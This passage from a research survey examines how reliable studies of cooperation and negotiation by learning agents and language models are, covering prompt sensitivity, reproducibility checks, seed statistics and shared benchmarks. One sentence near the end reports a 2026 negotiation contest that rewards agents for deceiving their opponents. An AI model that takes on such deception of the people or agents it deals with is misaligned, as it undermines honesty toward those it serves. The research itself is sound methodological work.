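Ye and colleagues found that other changes had smaller effects. Describing the choices as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" generally raised cooperation compared with neutral wording. Presenting the history of play as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics, mostly changed the cooperation rate by less than 10 percentage points. They treat only some of this sensitivity as a flaw. Moral wording arguably changes the situation the players are in, so a claim about cooperation should specify the wording, but adding a bullet point should not affect whether players cooperate.

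*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a follow-up study with four families of models, found that repeated play between agents could amplify or dampen the effect of a change in presentation, depending on the model and the change. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect on a group from tests of a single agent.

The choice of model can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial. Hosted models may also behave differently when researchers rerun the same prompt later.

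Training could make an agent less sensitive to the wording of its prompt, or it could make the agent negotiate well only with the prompt used in training. Liu and colleagues kept the structure of their buyer's prompt the same in training and testing, so their results do not show which happened. An easy way to find out would be to test the trained buyer with reworded instructions that have the same meaning.

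### The Concordia contest

The 2024 successor to the Melting Pot contest took place in Concordia, a simulation environment in which agents describe their actions in ordinary language. Like the earlier contest, it tested agents with unfamiliar partners. The scenarios ranged from negotiation to collective action, and agents scored well if they found opportunities for mutual gain. Entrants designed the prompts and memory around a language model but did not train its weights.

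The organisers reported in 2025 that the agents fell far short of what reliable cooperation with strangers would require. The agents struggled most when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. These results are for models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The contest is still a useful contrast to the haggling studies, where Liu and colleagues' buyer met new sellers but always played the same game.

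### Strategic reasoning or familiar text

Liu and colleagues conclude that their buyer developed "generalized strategic logic". A sceptic could reply that language models are trained on many accounts of haggling and the prisoner's dilemma, and reproduce what people usually say and do in such situations. If so, a model could play a well-known game sensibly without reasoning from the payoffs.

The clearest evidence for the sceptic comes from models that were not trained to negotiate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models from 2024 play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. When asked only for a move, the three larger models cooperated in every round, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected. Steady cooperation can be sensible in a repeated game, so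 the researchers looked for its cause.

The models still cooperated when the name of the game was removed and when the payoffs were rescaled. They stopped cooperating when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so they were evidently responding more to the words than to the incentives. The models also played 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of these games and Llama-3-70B in none.

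Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a possible mechanism for how Llama-3-8B chooses between cooperating and defecting. The model's internal state favoured defecting through about three quarters of its layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, before falling to 39% in the last layer. The researchers could move the model from certain defection to near-certain cooperation by changing its internal state along a single direction.

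This evidence also has limits. When the researchers asked the larger models to reason step by step, Llama-3-70B defected almost all the time and the other two moved much closer to equilibrium play. A model's immediate response to a word therefore need not determine what it does after reasoning. The models are also two years old, and nobody had trained them on the game.

Training changes the argument because the reward depends on results. The untrained buyer obtained 4% of the available gain in its deals with GPT-5.4 and the trained buyer 41%, so the original habits cannot explain the trained buyer's success on their own. However, opening low and calling an offer final are standard moves in human haggling. Training may have taught the buyer to use a familiar routine more consistently, and not to reason about a seller's position. The following tests would help to separate the two explanations:

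| Change at test time | Agent that reasons from payoffs | Agent that repeats a familiar routine |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names for the actions | behaves the same | may behave differently |
| Same names, but payoffs that make another action best | switches | tends to carry on as before |
| Same instructions in another format | behaves the same | may behave differently |
| Costs unusually close to list prices | adjusts as the seller holds firm | keeps demanding the usual discount |

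Researchers should run these tests on an agent that has finished training, because retraining would let it learn a new routine for each version. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the action labels and the order of the options, and shaping still worked, but they retrained the agents each time. Their result is therefore evidence for the training method more than for the reasoning of any one agent.

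The last test in the table would reveal the most about the haggling buyer. An unyielding seller might have a high cost, or might only be following instructions to refuse. The trained buyer got 13% of the available gain from unyielding sellers, which shows persistence. Varying the seller's cost and stubbornness separately would show whether the buyer can also tell when there is little left to gain.

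## Whether published results can be reproduced

Researchers who introduce a learning rule usually compare it with older ones, which they have to run themselves, often in a game with different payoffs or a different length. If an older rule does badly, it may have a real weakness, or the researchers may have set it up wrongly. Lee and colleagues tried to rule out a faulty set-up before they entered any rival in the tournament against DUOS, their own rule. For most rivals, they tried to reproduce a result from the paper that introduced the rule, and they wrote down almost all the pass criteria before running the checks.

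### Rerunning the rival methods

The supplement to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* gives the criterion and the result of every check. The table shows the main checks. Scores are points per round in the prisoner's dilemma and totals over 240 steps in the Coin Game.

| Method and game | Criterion | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, prisoner's dilemma | none set in advance; published values −1.06 for LOLA, −1.98 for naive learners | −1.04 and −1.98 | match |
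| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 ± 0.1, and −2.14 ± 0.2 for its naive opponent | −0.48 and −0.47, opponent −2.17 and −2.18 (two seeds) | pass |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | at least 33.2, and at most −18.5 for its opponent, in two of three seeds | 70.9 and −75.0, with two of three seeds passing | pass, stronger than published |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | at least 3.15 | 2.97 on average, with one of three seeds passing | fail, but entered with a warning |
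| Reciprocator, prisoner's dilemma | shapes its opponent in five of eight seeds | published formula 0 of 8, released code 8 of 8 | entered with the released code |
| LOQA, prisoner's dilemma | published policy in two of three seeds | settings in the paper 1 of 3, settings in the code 0 of 3 | fail, excluded |
| Advantage Alignment, prisoner's dilemma | published policy | 0 of 6 | fail, excluded |

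The reproduced values for LOLA matched the published ones almost exactly. However, this check did not cover the version of LOLA used in the tournament, which has to estimate its co-player's policy from observed moves. M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than originally reported. That counts as a pass, but the discrepancy made M-FOS a harder opponent than the published figures would suggest.

Reciprocator shows that a mismatch between a paper and its code can greatly affect results. All eight training runs using the printed formula failed, while all eight using the released code succeeded. If the eight successes had been distributed at random among the 16 runs, they would all have been in the same group of eight only about once in 6,400 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

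The Coin Game check for Reciprocator shows why a reproduction needs a control. Lee and colleagues measured how often a naive opponent picked up coins of its own colour, a sign that Reciprocator had taught it to cooperate. The rate was 61.7%, and all four runs passed the 52% threshold. But one of two control runs, in which two naive learners played without Reciprocator, also passed, with a rate of 53.1%, so the researchers recorded the check as uninformative.

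### How much a failed check proves

LOQA's failure to reproduce is weak evidence because it rests on so few runs. If LOQA learned the published policy in 70% of training runs, it would still fail a test that requires two successes in three runs about 22% of the time. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 91%, using an exact 95% interval. The attempt with the settings from the released code produced three more failures.

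Advantage Alignment's zero successes in six runs look more damaging, since a method that works half the time would fail all six less than 2% of the time. However, the released code did not cover the prisoner's dilemma experiment, so Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct it. They built it on LOQA's code, which had failed its own check, so a single fault could explain both failures. They also could not find the payoffs in the paper, so they ran three seeds with the payoffs used in LOLA and LOQA and three with 1.5 added to each payoff, which makes the four payoffs average zero.

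The criteria also varied in strictness. M-FOS had to come within 0.1 points of a published number in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it only had to beat a naive learner. SHAPER and LOQA each passed on one of three seeds with the main settings, yet SHAPER was entered in the tournament with a warning and LOQA was left out. Setting criteria in advance limits how far researchers can adjust them to suit the results, but here a single group with a competing method chose them, and its paper is a preprint. If this group failed to reproduce a result, that means a competent team could not get it from the published material with moderate effort, but it does not prove the original result wrong.

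### Settings that change the result

Some of the differences arose because a paper and its code give different values for the same setting. In matching pennies, M-FOS scored 0.134 with the learning rate listed in its paper and 0.194 with the rate in the paper's script, which is ten times higher. The published score was 0.20, so it probably came from the script. For SHAPER in the prisoner's dilemma, the paper lists 5,000 rounds of training and a learning rate of 0.01, while the configuration files list 1,000 rounds and a rate of 0.1.

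*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) also gives conflicting settings. For the prisoner's dilemma, the text gives 4,500 training iterations, but the caption of the figure showing the resulting policy gives 7,000. The paper also mentions that agents eventually settle into constant cooperation and then become less likely to retaliate, so a run that resembles tit-for-tat after 4,500 iterations might no longer do so after 7,000. For the Coin Game, the discount factor is 0.7 in the text and 0.96 in the table of settings. A reward ten steps away keeps 3% of its value at 0.7 and 66% at 0.96, so the incentives are very different for an agent that has to walk to a coin.

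Scaling the payoffs can change what an agent learns even when the game is strategically the same. Doubling every reward doubles the updates of an ordinary gradient learner, and halving its step size undoes the change. LOLA needs a further correction because its shaping term multiplies a gradient of the agent's return by a gradient of the co-player's return, so it grows with the square of the payoffs.

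The earlier example of LOLA learning tit-for-tat shows the effect. Naive learning pushed down the probability of answering cooperation with cooperation by ½, and the shaping term pushed it up by 1. If we halve all the payoffs and change nothing else, both pushes become ¼ and cancel, so the agent no longer learns to return cooperation.

A step size is also hard to interpret without its units. At a discount factor of 0.96, the discounted sum of rewards is 25 times the average reward per round, because 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. A step size of 1 on the sum therefore produces the same learner as a step size of 25 on the average. The naive learner in Lee and colleagues' tournament had this step size, which made it learn faster than any naive learner DUOS had trained against.

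**Episode length** matters most for methods that need time to influence a co-player. A SHAPER agent trained in its paper's format of 100 matches with 100 rounds each earned 3.63 points per round in that format, but only 2.67 in the tournament's format of 50 matches with 20 rounds each. Lee and colleagues set SHAPER's bar at 3.15, halfway between these scores, to test whether retraining in the shorter format would recover at least half of the loss. Reciprocator's effect in the Coin Game originally appeared after about 25 episodes, but the tournament stopped at 16.

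**Parameter sharing** is easy to overlook. In their main experiments, Aghajohari and colleagues trained one LOQA agent against itself, so both players used the same network. When they trained two separate agents in the Coin Game, the results were similar but the agents cooperated less with each other. Someone who reimplements LOQA with two networks may get less cooperation without having made a mistake.

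Tuning usually favours the method the researchers designed. Aghajohari and colleagues compared how well three methods cope with larger Coin Game maps. They ran POLA and M-FOS on every map with the settings from those methods' public repositories, but increased LOQA's batch size to 2,048 to reduce noise. Only LOQA reached the strictest performance threshold on maps larger than 3 × 3, but the researchers had set that threshold high because LOQA earned much more on large maps. LOQA may well scale better, but a fairer test would fix the thresholds first and give every method the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings.

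### Why episodes are not enough

In deep reinforcement learning, a trained agent may by chance do better in one episode than in another, and training the agent again with a different seed may produce a different policy. Researchers can average out the differences between episodes with little compute by playing more of them, but they have to repeat the training to measure how much the learned policies vary.

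Suppose a study has R training runs with E episodes each. If the average scores of the runs have a standard deviation of s, and episodes within a run have a standard deviation of e, the standard error of the overall average is

√(s²/R + e²/(R·E))

With five runs, 100 episodes per run, s = 0.5 and e = 1, the standard error is 0.23. A researcher who treats all 500 episodes as independent would calculate 0.05 and publish a confidence interval less than a quarter as wide as it should be. Playing a million episodes per run would reduce the correct standard error only to 0.22.

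In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, each pair of trained agents played 128,000 rounds, but DUOS had only five training runs and SHAPER three. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling training runs rather than rounds. Their bootstrap drew runs at random with replacement and recalculated every score, repeating this 2,000 times. The 95% intervals for the average scaled score over the five games were 0.78 to 0.85 for DUOS and 0.64 to 0.78 for SHAPER.

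These intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling three runs with replacement gives only ten different combinations, and none contains a result worse than the worst observed run. The intervals also treat the games and entrants as fixed, although adding one entrant changed the ranking in Chicken. For a simple average, a 95% interval based on the t-distribution accounts for small samples by extending 2.78 standard errors either side of the average with five runs and 4.30 with three, compared with 1.96 in a large sample.

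Comparing two versions of a method on the same seeds can make a small study more informative, because it removes the variation that both versions share. Lee and colleagues did this to measure what DUOS gained from training against exploiters. In matching pennies, DUOS's tournament score rose by only 0.043, but the interval, from 0.022 to 0.065, excluded zero. In Stag Hunt, the average gain was larger, at 0.178, but it varied so much between seeds that the interval, from −0.037 to 0.392, included zero.

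### Following a protocol

An established evaluation protocol makes studies easier to compare, but it may not measure what the researchers want to know. In Commons Harvest, Duque and colleagues followed the protocol of the Melting Pot contest. They trained ten Advantage Alignment agents, chose the best and evaluated it 100 times. It averaged 1.63 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.94 for the next best method.

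The 100 evaluations measure how good the best of the ten agents is, but not how well another team should expect a single agent trained with the same method to perform. If the scores of training runs follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best agent makes sense in a contest, where each team submits a finished product, but a claim about the learning rule should be based on the scores of all ten.

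For their two-player games, Duque and colleagues adopted the protocol from the LOQA study, in which trained agents play a range of other policies without further learning. In the Coin Game, they paired ten runs of each method with ten runs of every other method, which gives 100 combinations for each pair of methods. Each run appears in ten of these combinations, so the 100 results are not independent, and a confidence interval should be computed by resampling the runs of both methods.

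This protocol also measures something different from Lee and colleagues' tournament, where agents kept adapting to each other from match to match. A method could do well in one test and badly in the other without any error in either study. The Coin Game also differed. Duque and colleagues give the penalty for losing a coin as 3 points, while Lee and colleagues used 2. By the earlier calculation, two defectors who pick up every coin each earn 0 points per coin with a penalty of 2 and −0.25 with a penalty of 3, although they behave identically.

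### When an average describes no run

Results from a small number of runs are especially hard to summarise in social dilemmas, because training usually ends in either cooperation or defection. Suppose six of ten runs reach mutual cooperation, worth 3 points per round, and four reach mutual defection, worth 1. The mean is 2.2, with a 95% t-interval from about 1.5 to 2.9. But no run earned close to 2.2, and another trained pair would probably earn either 3 or 1.

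Reporting that six of ten runs cooperated is more informative. A standard interval for a proportion (Wilson's method) then puts the true share of cooperating runs between 31% and 83%, so ten runs are weak evidence of how reliable a method is. The researcher has to define a cooperating run before looking at the results, and should plot every run as a point so that readers can see whether the two groups are separate. In bargaining games the plot should show both players' payoffs, because a plot of totals would partly hide groups like the three among Stastny and colleagues' LOLA pairs.

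Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, can help detect such groups. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms on 20 games that mix cooperation and competition, with seven seeds per setting. They used the test before making certain claims about the mechanism behind a result. With seven runs, the test can detect only a very clear split, so a negative result would not show that all runs behaved alike.

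Some of Pant and Yu's runs also broke down numerically and produced values that were not numbers. They report the fraction of results in each setting that stayed finite, rather than labelling each algorithm a success or a failure. Averaging only the runs that finished without such errors can be misleading. If three of seven runs fail and the other four cooperate, that average would show full cooperation, although the method cooperated in only four of the seven runs.

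### Hosted language models

A researcher who trains a small network can usually save it and test the same agent again. Many researchers who study language models instead send prompts to a company's servers, so they control neither the weights nor the software that runs them. A common precaution is to set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. The model should then always pick the most likely next word and give the same answer to the same prompt.

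Setting a model's temperature to zero may not make its results reproducible. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five hosted models in a *collective-risk dilemma*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. Sets of ten games with identical settings contained an average of 5.5 different records at temperature zero and 6.6 at 0.7. The service accepted a random seed but did not return identical text when given the same one.

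Two records counted as the same only if each of the six players made the same ten moves in both, so one changed move out of 60 made a game count as different. If each move had an independent 1% chance of changing, 45% of games would differ from the usual record. A changed move also alters the history that every player sees in the next round, which can lead to further changes.

The models' average behaviour was much more stable than the individual games. When copies of the same model played together, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero changed no model's average contribution by more than about 0.3 units out of 40. A rerun at the original temperature, with extra questions that were not part of the game, also gave similar averages. Finer patterns were less reliable. xAI's Grok 4.20 appeared to contribute more as the risk increased, both in the original run and at temperature zero, but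 not in the rerun, so Huynh and colleagues did not interpret the pattern.

In this study, each game counts as one observation because its six players respond to the same history. An interval computed from ten games therefore has a sample size of ten, even though the games contain 600 moves. Those ten results describe one version of one model. A claim about language models in general would require counting each model as one observation, and the study includes only five.

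Games that are run separately can still share random numbers. The simulation decided whether a group that missed the target lost its savings by comparing the risk with a random number, and it reused the same ten numbers in every condition. All ten were below 0.47, so every group that missed the target at a risk of 50% or more lost its savings. In the main experiment, 96 of the 143 groups that missed the target lost their savings, compared with about 69 expected from the stated risks. The simulation never showed the models these numbers, so their choices were unaffected, but average winnings would have exaggerated how much groups lost by missing the target. Huynh and colleagues avoided this by calculating each player's expected payoff from the contributions.

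If all ten games end the same way, every bootstrap sample is identical and the bootstrap interval has zero width. Huynh and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that a model is deterministic. After ten identical games, the chance that the next one will differ could still be as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% limit.

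## Shared software and benchmarks

Lee and colleagues had to rebuild several rival learning rules and make them all work with one version of each game before they could run their tournament. Shared software saves much of this work. It also keeps the teams that use it from accidentally testing on different versions of a game, with different partners or scoring code. Researchers who study cooperation have mostly built collections of games, while those in automated negotiation have built offer protocols and hold a tournament every year.

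### What each tool offers

Melting Pot is the main suite that comes with unfamiliar test partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) hoped it would become a standard benchmark. Google DeepMind's project page now lists over 50 games and over 256 scenarios, but development seems to have slowed. In February 2026, Google DeepMind was distributing version 2.3.1, and the only news item was still the 2023 contest. Google does not officially support the software.

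Two newer tools, SocialJax and JaxMARL, run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can simulate thousands of copies of a game at once. SocialJax, which Guo, Shi and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, has nine social dilemmas and a set of learning algorithms, but no held-out co-players. JaxMARL is mainly for teams of agents, and Guo, Shi and colleagues say its only games related to social dilemmas are a version of the Coin Game and STORM, which plays out matrix games on a grid. FLAIROx's *JaxMARL* page lists eight baseline algorithms, some of which, such as VDN, assume that all agents share one reward.

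PettingZoo is most useful as a standard interface for exchanging observations, actions and rewards between a game and learning code. Melting Pot and Coopetition-Gym both work with it. Guo, Shi and colleagues say it includes Stag Hunt and Chicken, but Pant and Yu's list of its game families, such as Atari, board and card games, includes no obvious social dilemma.

OpenSpiel is a broad library of games and game-theoretic algorithms. Its documentation covers games with any mix of shared and opposed interests, and tools for computing exploitability. Its *Available games* list includes Bargaining, in which agents negotiate for items.

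The games in Coopetition-Gym, which Pant and Yu released in May 2026, draw on research about business relationships. Researchers can reward each agent for its own payoff, for its own payoff plus a weighted share of the others', or for the group's average. The package includes learning algorithms, 101 policies that always cooperate at a fixed level, two simple heuristics, and seven programs that calculate reference policies from game theory.

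The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. Its organizers announced the 2026 results in August and are preparing the 2027 edition. Its main leagues use NegMAS, a Python library with several negotiation protocols, ready-made negotiators and support for agents written for Genius, an older platform.

| Tool | Games | Bargaining problem? | Test partners | Measures | Speed | State in 2026 |
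|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | over 50 gridworlds | yes, but without offers | trained bots in over 256 scenarios | tested agents' return | 2,700–12,000 steps per second for one copy | version 2.3.1 in February |
| SocialJax | 9 gridworld dilemmas | no | none | return and one count per game | 0.6–3.4 million steps per second for 4,096 copies | published at ICLR |
| JaxMARL | mostly team games | none listed | none listed | return | many copies on a GPU | package available in August |
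| OpenSpiel | board, card and matrix games, Coin Game | yes, with offers | computed best responses | return, exploitability | core in C++ | documentation available in June |
| PettingZoo | Atari, board, card and team games | none listed | none listed | return | runs on ordinary processors | other suites use its interface |
| Coopetition-Gym | 20 abstract games | one, without separate offers | fixed and calculated policies | return, comparison with calculated policies, response to partners | about $1.60 per training run | first version in May |
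| ANAC and NegMAS | negotiations and supply chains | yes, with offers | past entrants, ready-made negotiators | utility, profit, distance from the Nash solution | negotiations run in parallel | NegMAS 0.16 in development |

The speeds of Melting Pot and SocialJax come from Guo, Shi and colleagues' tests with random actions. The cost per run for Coopetition-Gym is the $10,500 that Pant and Yu spent divided by the 6,720 runs in their main study (16 algorithms, 20 games, three kinds of reward and seven seeds).

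### What faster simulation changes

Guo, Shi and colleagues compared SocialJax with Melting Pot on a machine with one Nvidia A100 GPU and 14 processor cores. Training for a billion steps in the Coin Game took less than 3 hours in SocialJax. In Melting Pot it took around 150 hours with the RLlib training library and 1,300 hours with the Stable-Baselines3 library.

The gain comes from running many copies of the game in parallel. A single copy of the Coin Game is slower in SocialJax, at 2,000 steps per second compared with 12,000 in Melting Pot. With 4,096 copies, SocialJax reaches 3.4 million steps per second. At that rate, a billion steps would take about five minutes. Most of the three hours therefore probably goes into learning, and a faster simulator would save little.

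The main benefit is that researchers can run more seeds. At the speeds above, comparing five learning rules with ten training runs each would take about six days in SocialJax and more than ten months in Melting Pot with RLlib, on the same machine. Using only three or five seeds is therefore harder to justify in games that run this fast.

Cross-play between the finished agents takes much less compute than training them. The 50 agents form 1,225 pairs, and running 30 episodes of 1,000 steps for each pair takes about 37 million steps, less than 4% of a single training run. For two-player games, a team with enough compute to train all the seeds can therefore test every pair.

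Testing every possible group is much harder when groups are larger. With 50 agents to choose from, there are about 232 million ways to fill the seven places in Clean Up, if an agent may fill more than one place. Playing one episode with each group would take over four days at SocialJax's top speed for that game, and longer once neural networks choose the actions. One copy of Melting Pot's version would take almost three years. A faster simulator lets researchers test a much larger sample of groups, but they still have to decide which groups to sample.

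SocialJax cannot simply replace Melting Pot, because its maps differ and its agents receive a grid of numbers instead of images. In the open version of Commons Harvest, for example, agents trained on a shared reward scored between 51 and 66 in Melting Pot and 420 in SocialJax. The learning algorithms also differed, so these scores cannot show which agents were better at sharing the apples.

For the same reason, SocialJax users cannot borrow Melting Pot's bots, which learned to act on different maps and images. They would also struggle to rerun the original baselines in the new suite, since Guo, Shi and colleagues report that the code for three of Melting Pot's learning algorithms is not public. Researchers who switch to the faster suite can therefore run more seeds, but they cannot test their agents with unfamiliar partners unless they train new bots. *Marl-JAX*, by Mehta and colleagues,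 presents software that trains a population of agents and tests how well it performs with varied background agents, which would help with part of this work.

### Dilemmas without offers, offers without dilemmas

The cooperation suites mostly test whether agents show restraint or contribute to a public good. Melting Pot includes a version of the concert game, but its agents can only show what they want by moving around the map. In Coopetition-Gym, every action is a single number that sets how much an agent cooperates, so even in its CooperativeNegotiation game, an agent has no separate actions for proposing and accepting a split.

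In ANAC, agents make explicit offers. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with 43 teams in two leagues. In the Automated Negotiation League, two agents took turns making offers, with a deadline of between 10 and 10,000 rounds. Each agent knew the value of every possible deal to both sides, but not its opponent's *reservation value*, the payoff the opponent would receive if the talks failed. Each agent therefore knew only half of the disagreement point, which consists of both reservation values.

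An agent gains a lot from a good estimate of its opponent's hidden reservation value, which is what the opponent receives without a deal. Suppose two agents divide 1 point and the opponent's reservation value is 0.30. An agent that knows this can offer 0.31 in the last round and keep 0.69. If it believes the value is 0.20 and offers 0.21, a selfish opponent refuses and the agent gets only its own reservation value. This league did not penalize delay, and most entrants waited until the last moment to act. A random time limit, like the one Cao and colleagues used, would make waiting riskier.

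But the league has no social dilemma once the agents agree. The software automatically gives each agent the value of the deal, so neither has to decide whether to keep to it. The cooperation suites test whether agents resist the temptation to defect, but rarely let them negotiate what each should do. Real agreements often involve both problems. For example, two firms may disagree about how to divide the cost of a joint project, and then each be tempted to do less than it promised.

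The OpenSpiel library includes both social dilemmas, such as the Coin Game, and bargaining games, such as Bargaining, but researchers still have to choose the co-players, the information agents receive and the measures. Two teams that use OpenSpiel can therefore run experiments that are hard to compare.

### How learned agents have fared in negotiation leagues

The best-documented result for a learned component in ANAC comes from the 2024 Automated Negotiation League. AgentRenting2024, which used a neural network to estimate its opponent's reservation value, finished third of 21 with an average score of 0.394. The winner, Shochan, scored 0.405 and also ranked first by closeness to the Nash solution. Estimating a reservation value is a prediction task, much narrower than learning a whole bargaining policy by trial and error.

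Shochan instead adjusted its strategy to the kind of negotiation it was in. For example, when concessions would help the opponent more than they would hurt Shochan, it conceded gradually rather than waiting for the deadline. Its success shows that a well-designed strategy could beat most opponents in 2024, but not how a policy trained with reinforcement learning would have done.

ANAC's Supply Chain Management League suits reinforcement learning better, because agents run factories over many simulated days. In its simpler track, OneShot, each factory has a target quantity to buy or sell every day and pays a penalty for trading too much or too little. The 2024 winner used a greedy rule that checked every combination of the offers it received. If it needed ten units and had offers of 3, 4, 6 and 8, it would find that 4 and 6 met the target exactly. The winner of the harder track adapted a textbook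 method for keeping inventories low.

Neither winner tried to predict its opponents' behavior, although several other entrants did. Planning quantities well was evidently enough to win, so a high score in this league is weak evidence of skill at bargaining over terms.

Learned agents are now easier to enter in the league because the organisers provided a standard reinforcement learning environment in 2024 and ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* page offers a template for a learning agent in each track. The page's leaderboards in October 2026 list only names and scores, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the agents had learned their behaviour. In OneShot, the top 13 agents are within 4% of the leader, so small differences in rank are hard to interpret without confidence intervals.

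NegMAS's list of publications also includes a 2021 reinforcement learning framework for negotiators and a 2024 general training environment for supply-chain negotiation, so the tools for entering learned agents exist. However, no published study compares learned policies with the strongest hand-written negotiators under the same conditions, with several training runs for each learning rule.

### What a common test would need

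A common test could combine the strengths of both traditions. Existing work supports some of the requirements below, and the others are inferences from the gaps between the tools.

- *Social dilemmas and asymmetric bargaining games.* Stastny and colleagues used both, and it is an inference from their results that a standard suite should require both. At least one game should include explicit offers, and at least one should combine a negotiation with a later temptation to break the deal.
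- *Released co-player policies.* One of ANAC's stated aims is to collect strategies as well as scenarios, and ANAC released all the agents submitted to its 2025 Automated Negotiation League. Extending this practice to trained agents is an inference. For the asymmetric concert game, the set should include agents that insist on Bach, agents that insist on Stravinsky and agents that alternate, because a single kind of partner would favour whichever convention it happened to share with the agent under test.
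- *Declared access to information.* This is also an inference. Each entry should state whether its learning rule used a co-player's parameters, rewards or private values, and how much practice it had. The 2024 negotiation league enforced equal access by giving every agent both sides' values for each deal and hiding only the reservation values.
- *Several measures.* Perolat and colleagues argued for this in 2017, and Trivedi and colleagues recommended several measures of social welfare after the Melting Pot contest. ANAC's *HAN*, a league in which agents negotiate with people, gave separate awards in 2026 for the agent's own advantage and for people's opinion of it.
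- *Verified baselines.* Lee and colleagues checked most rival methods against published results before entering them. A shared suite could run such checks once and publish the settings that passed.
- *Raw payoffs for every pairing.* Lee and colleagues published theirs. Making this compulsory is an inference, but it would let readers recalculate a ranking with another measure or without a particular entrant. For bargaining games, the data should include individual deals as well as averages.

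NegMAS may soon cover part of this list for negotiation. The release notes in its *History* describe a development version that builds a table of payoffs for every pair of strategies, including each strategy against itself. It can rank strategies by their payoffs in equilibrium and test whether the differences between them are statistically significant. It also reports the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the deal with the highest total welfare alongside the Nash solution.

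These analyses would be useful for cooperation games too. A researcher could apply the ranking methods used for negotiators to the payoffs from a Coin Game tournament. But this alone would not make scores from the two kinds of game comparable.

### Errors in shared code

Shared software can also spread errors to everyone who uses it. The NegMAS release notes describe several that could have distorted experiments. Under some settings, for instance, the simulator could cut off negotiations that still had rounds left, so a study would have underestimated how often the agents could reach a deal. Another error affected a component meant to return the opponent's true value for each deal, which returned 0.5 for every deal instead. Anyone who used it as the ideal case would have compared their agents with a baseline that had no information about the opponent's values.

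Albayaydh and Zhao had a similar problem with language models. In their first analysis, the models seemed to reach agreement much less often in free conversation than under a structured protocol, where the success rate was 100%. Part of the gap arose because the software failed to recognise some agreements. After they corrected the software, one model's success rate in free conversation was about 97%. The tasks in their benchmark have known best solutions, which also makes errors easier to spot.

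*OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduced the software suite of that name, marked each game and algorithm by how well the developers had tested it. Those with the highest mark had been tested thoroughly, in many cases against known values or published results. The Coin Game had a lower mark because the developers had tested their version only lightly. Other suites could adopt such labels, which help researchers decide which parts to check before relying on them.

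Reference figures need checking as well. Pant and Yu modelled four of their games on real business relationships and scored how well each simulation matched the historical record. For the joint venture between Samsung and Sony, they report 59 points out of 60 in one place and 58 in another, but give the percentage as 98.3% both times. A score of 58 would be 96.7%. The difference is small, but publishing the item-by-item scores would let readers check which total is correct.

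### Keeping the test from becoming the target

Researchers are likely to tune their methods to a common test. After enough attempts, a method may score highly only because it suits those particular games and partners. This problem is serious for small suites, where a person can write a separate strategy for each game, as the winners of the 2023 Melting Pot contest did.

One answer is to hide the test partners. Melting Pot's scenarios come with the software, so only researchers' own discipline stops them from repeatedly testing against these partners and adjusting their agents. An organiser could instead keep the partners on its own computers and run the agents that teams submit. ANAC asks teams to upload their agents, but in the supply chain league teams can watch their scores and upload new versions until the deadline. A common test should therefore limit the number of scored attempts and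 reserve some partners for the final evaluation.

Hidden partners also make results harder to check, because outside researchers cannot tell whether the partners behaved sensibly or favoured one method. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the partners and all their payoffs after each edition and replace them for the next, though this is an inference and not an established practice in these suites. Researchers could then reproduce old results, and new entrants would still face partners they had not seen.

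Another answer is to change the games, as the Automated Negotiation League does almost every year. Baarslag (2024), in *The Automated Negotiation League*, asked for agents that could handle private reservation values. In the Automated Negotiation League (2025), agents negotiated several deals in sequence. Baarslag (2026), in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026*, announced a contest in misleading the opponent. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* page, agents earned rewards for both the deal and the deception. Software can also vary the games automatically. Doğru, Keskin and colleagues (2024), in *NegoLog*, describe a platform that generates negotiation scenarios, and OpenSocialJax changes hidden rules from one episode to the next.

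Changing the task makes progress harder to measure, because an agent built for one year's league may be unable to play in the next. Keeping the task fixed makes gains easier to measure but can make them harder to interpret. The supply chain league had the same rules in 2023 and 2024, and every finalist in 2024 outperformed the previous winner. Aydoğan and colleagues regard this as a clear sign of progress. They may be right, but the teams could read the code of all earlier agents, so some of the improvement could have come from preparing for familiar rivals.

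A shared benchmark could keep a few games unchanged and replace the rest. If new methods improved only on the unchanged games, they would probably be overfitting. Improvement on both sets would be more convincing, provided that organisers also ran the older methods on the new games to check that those games weren't just easier.
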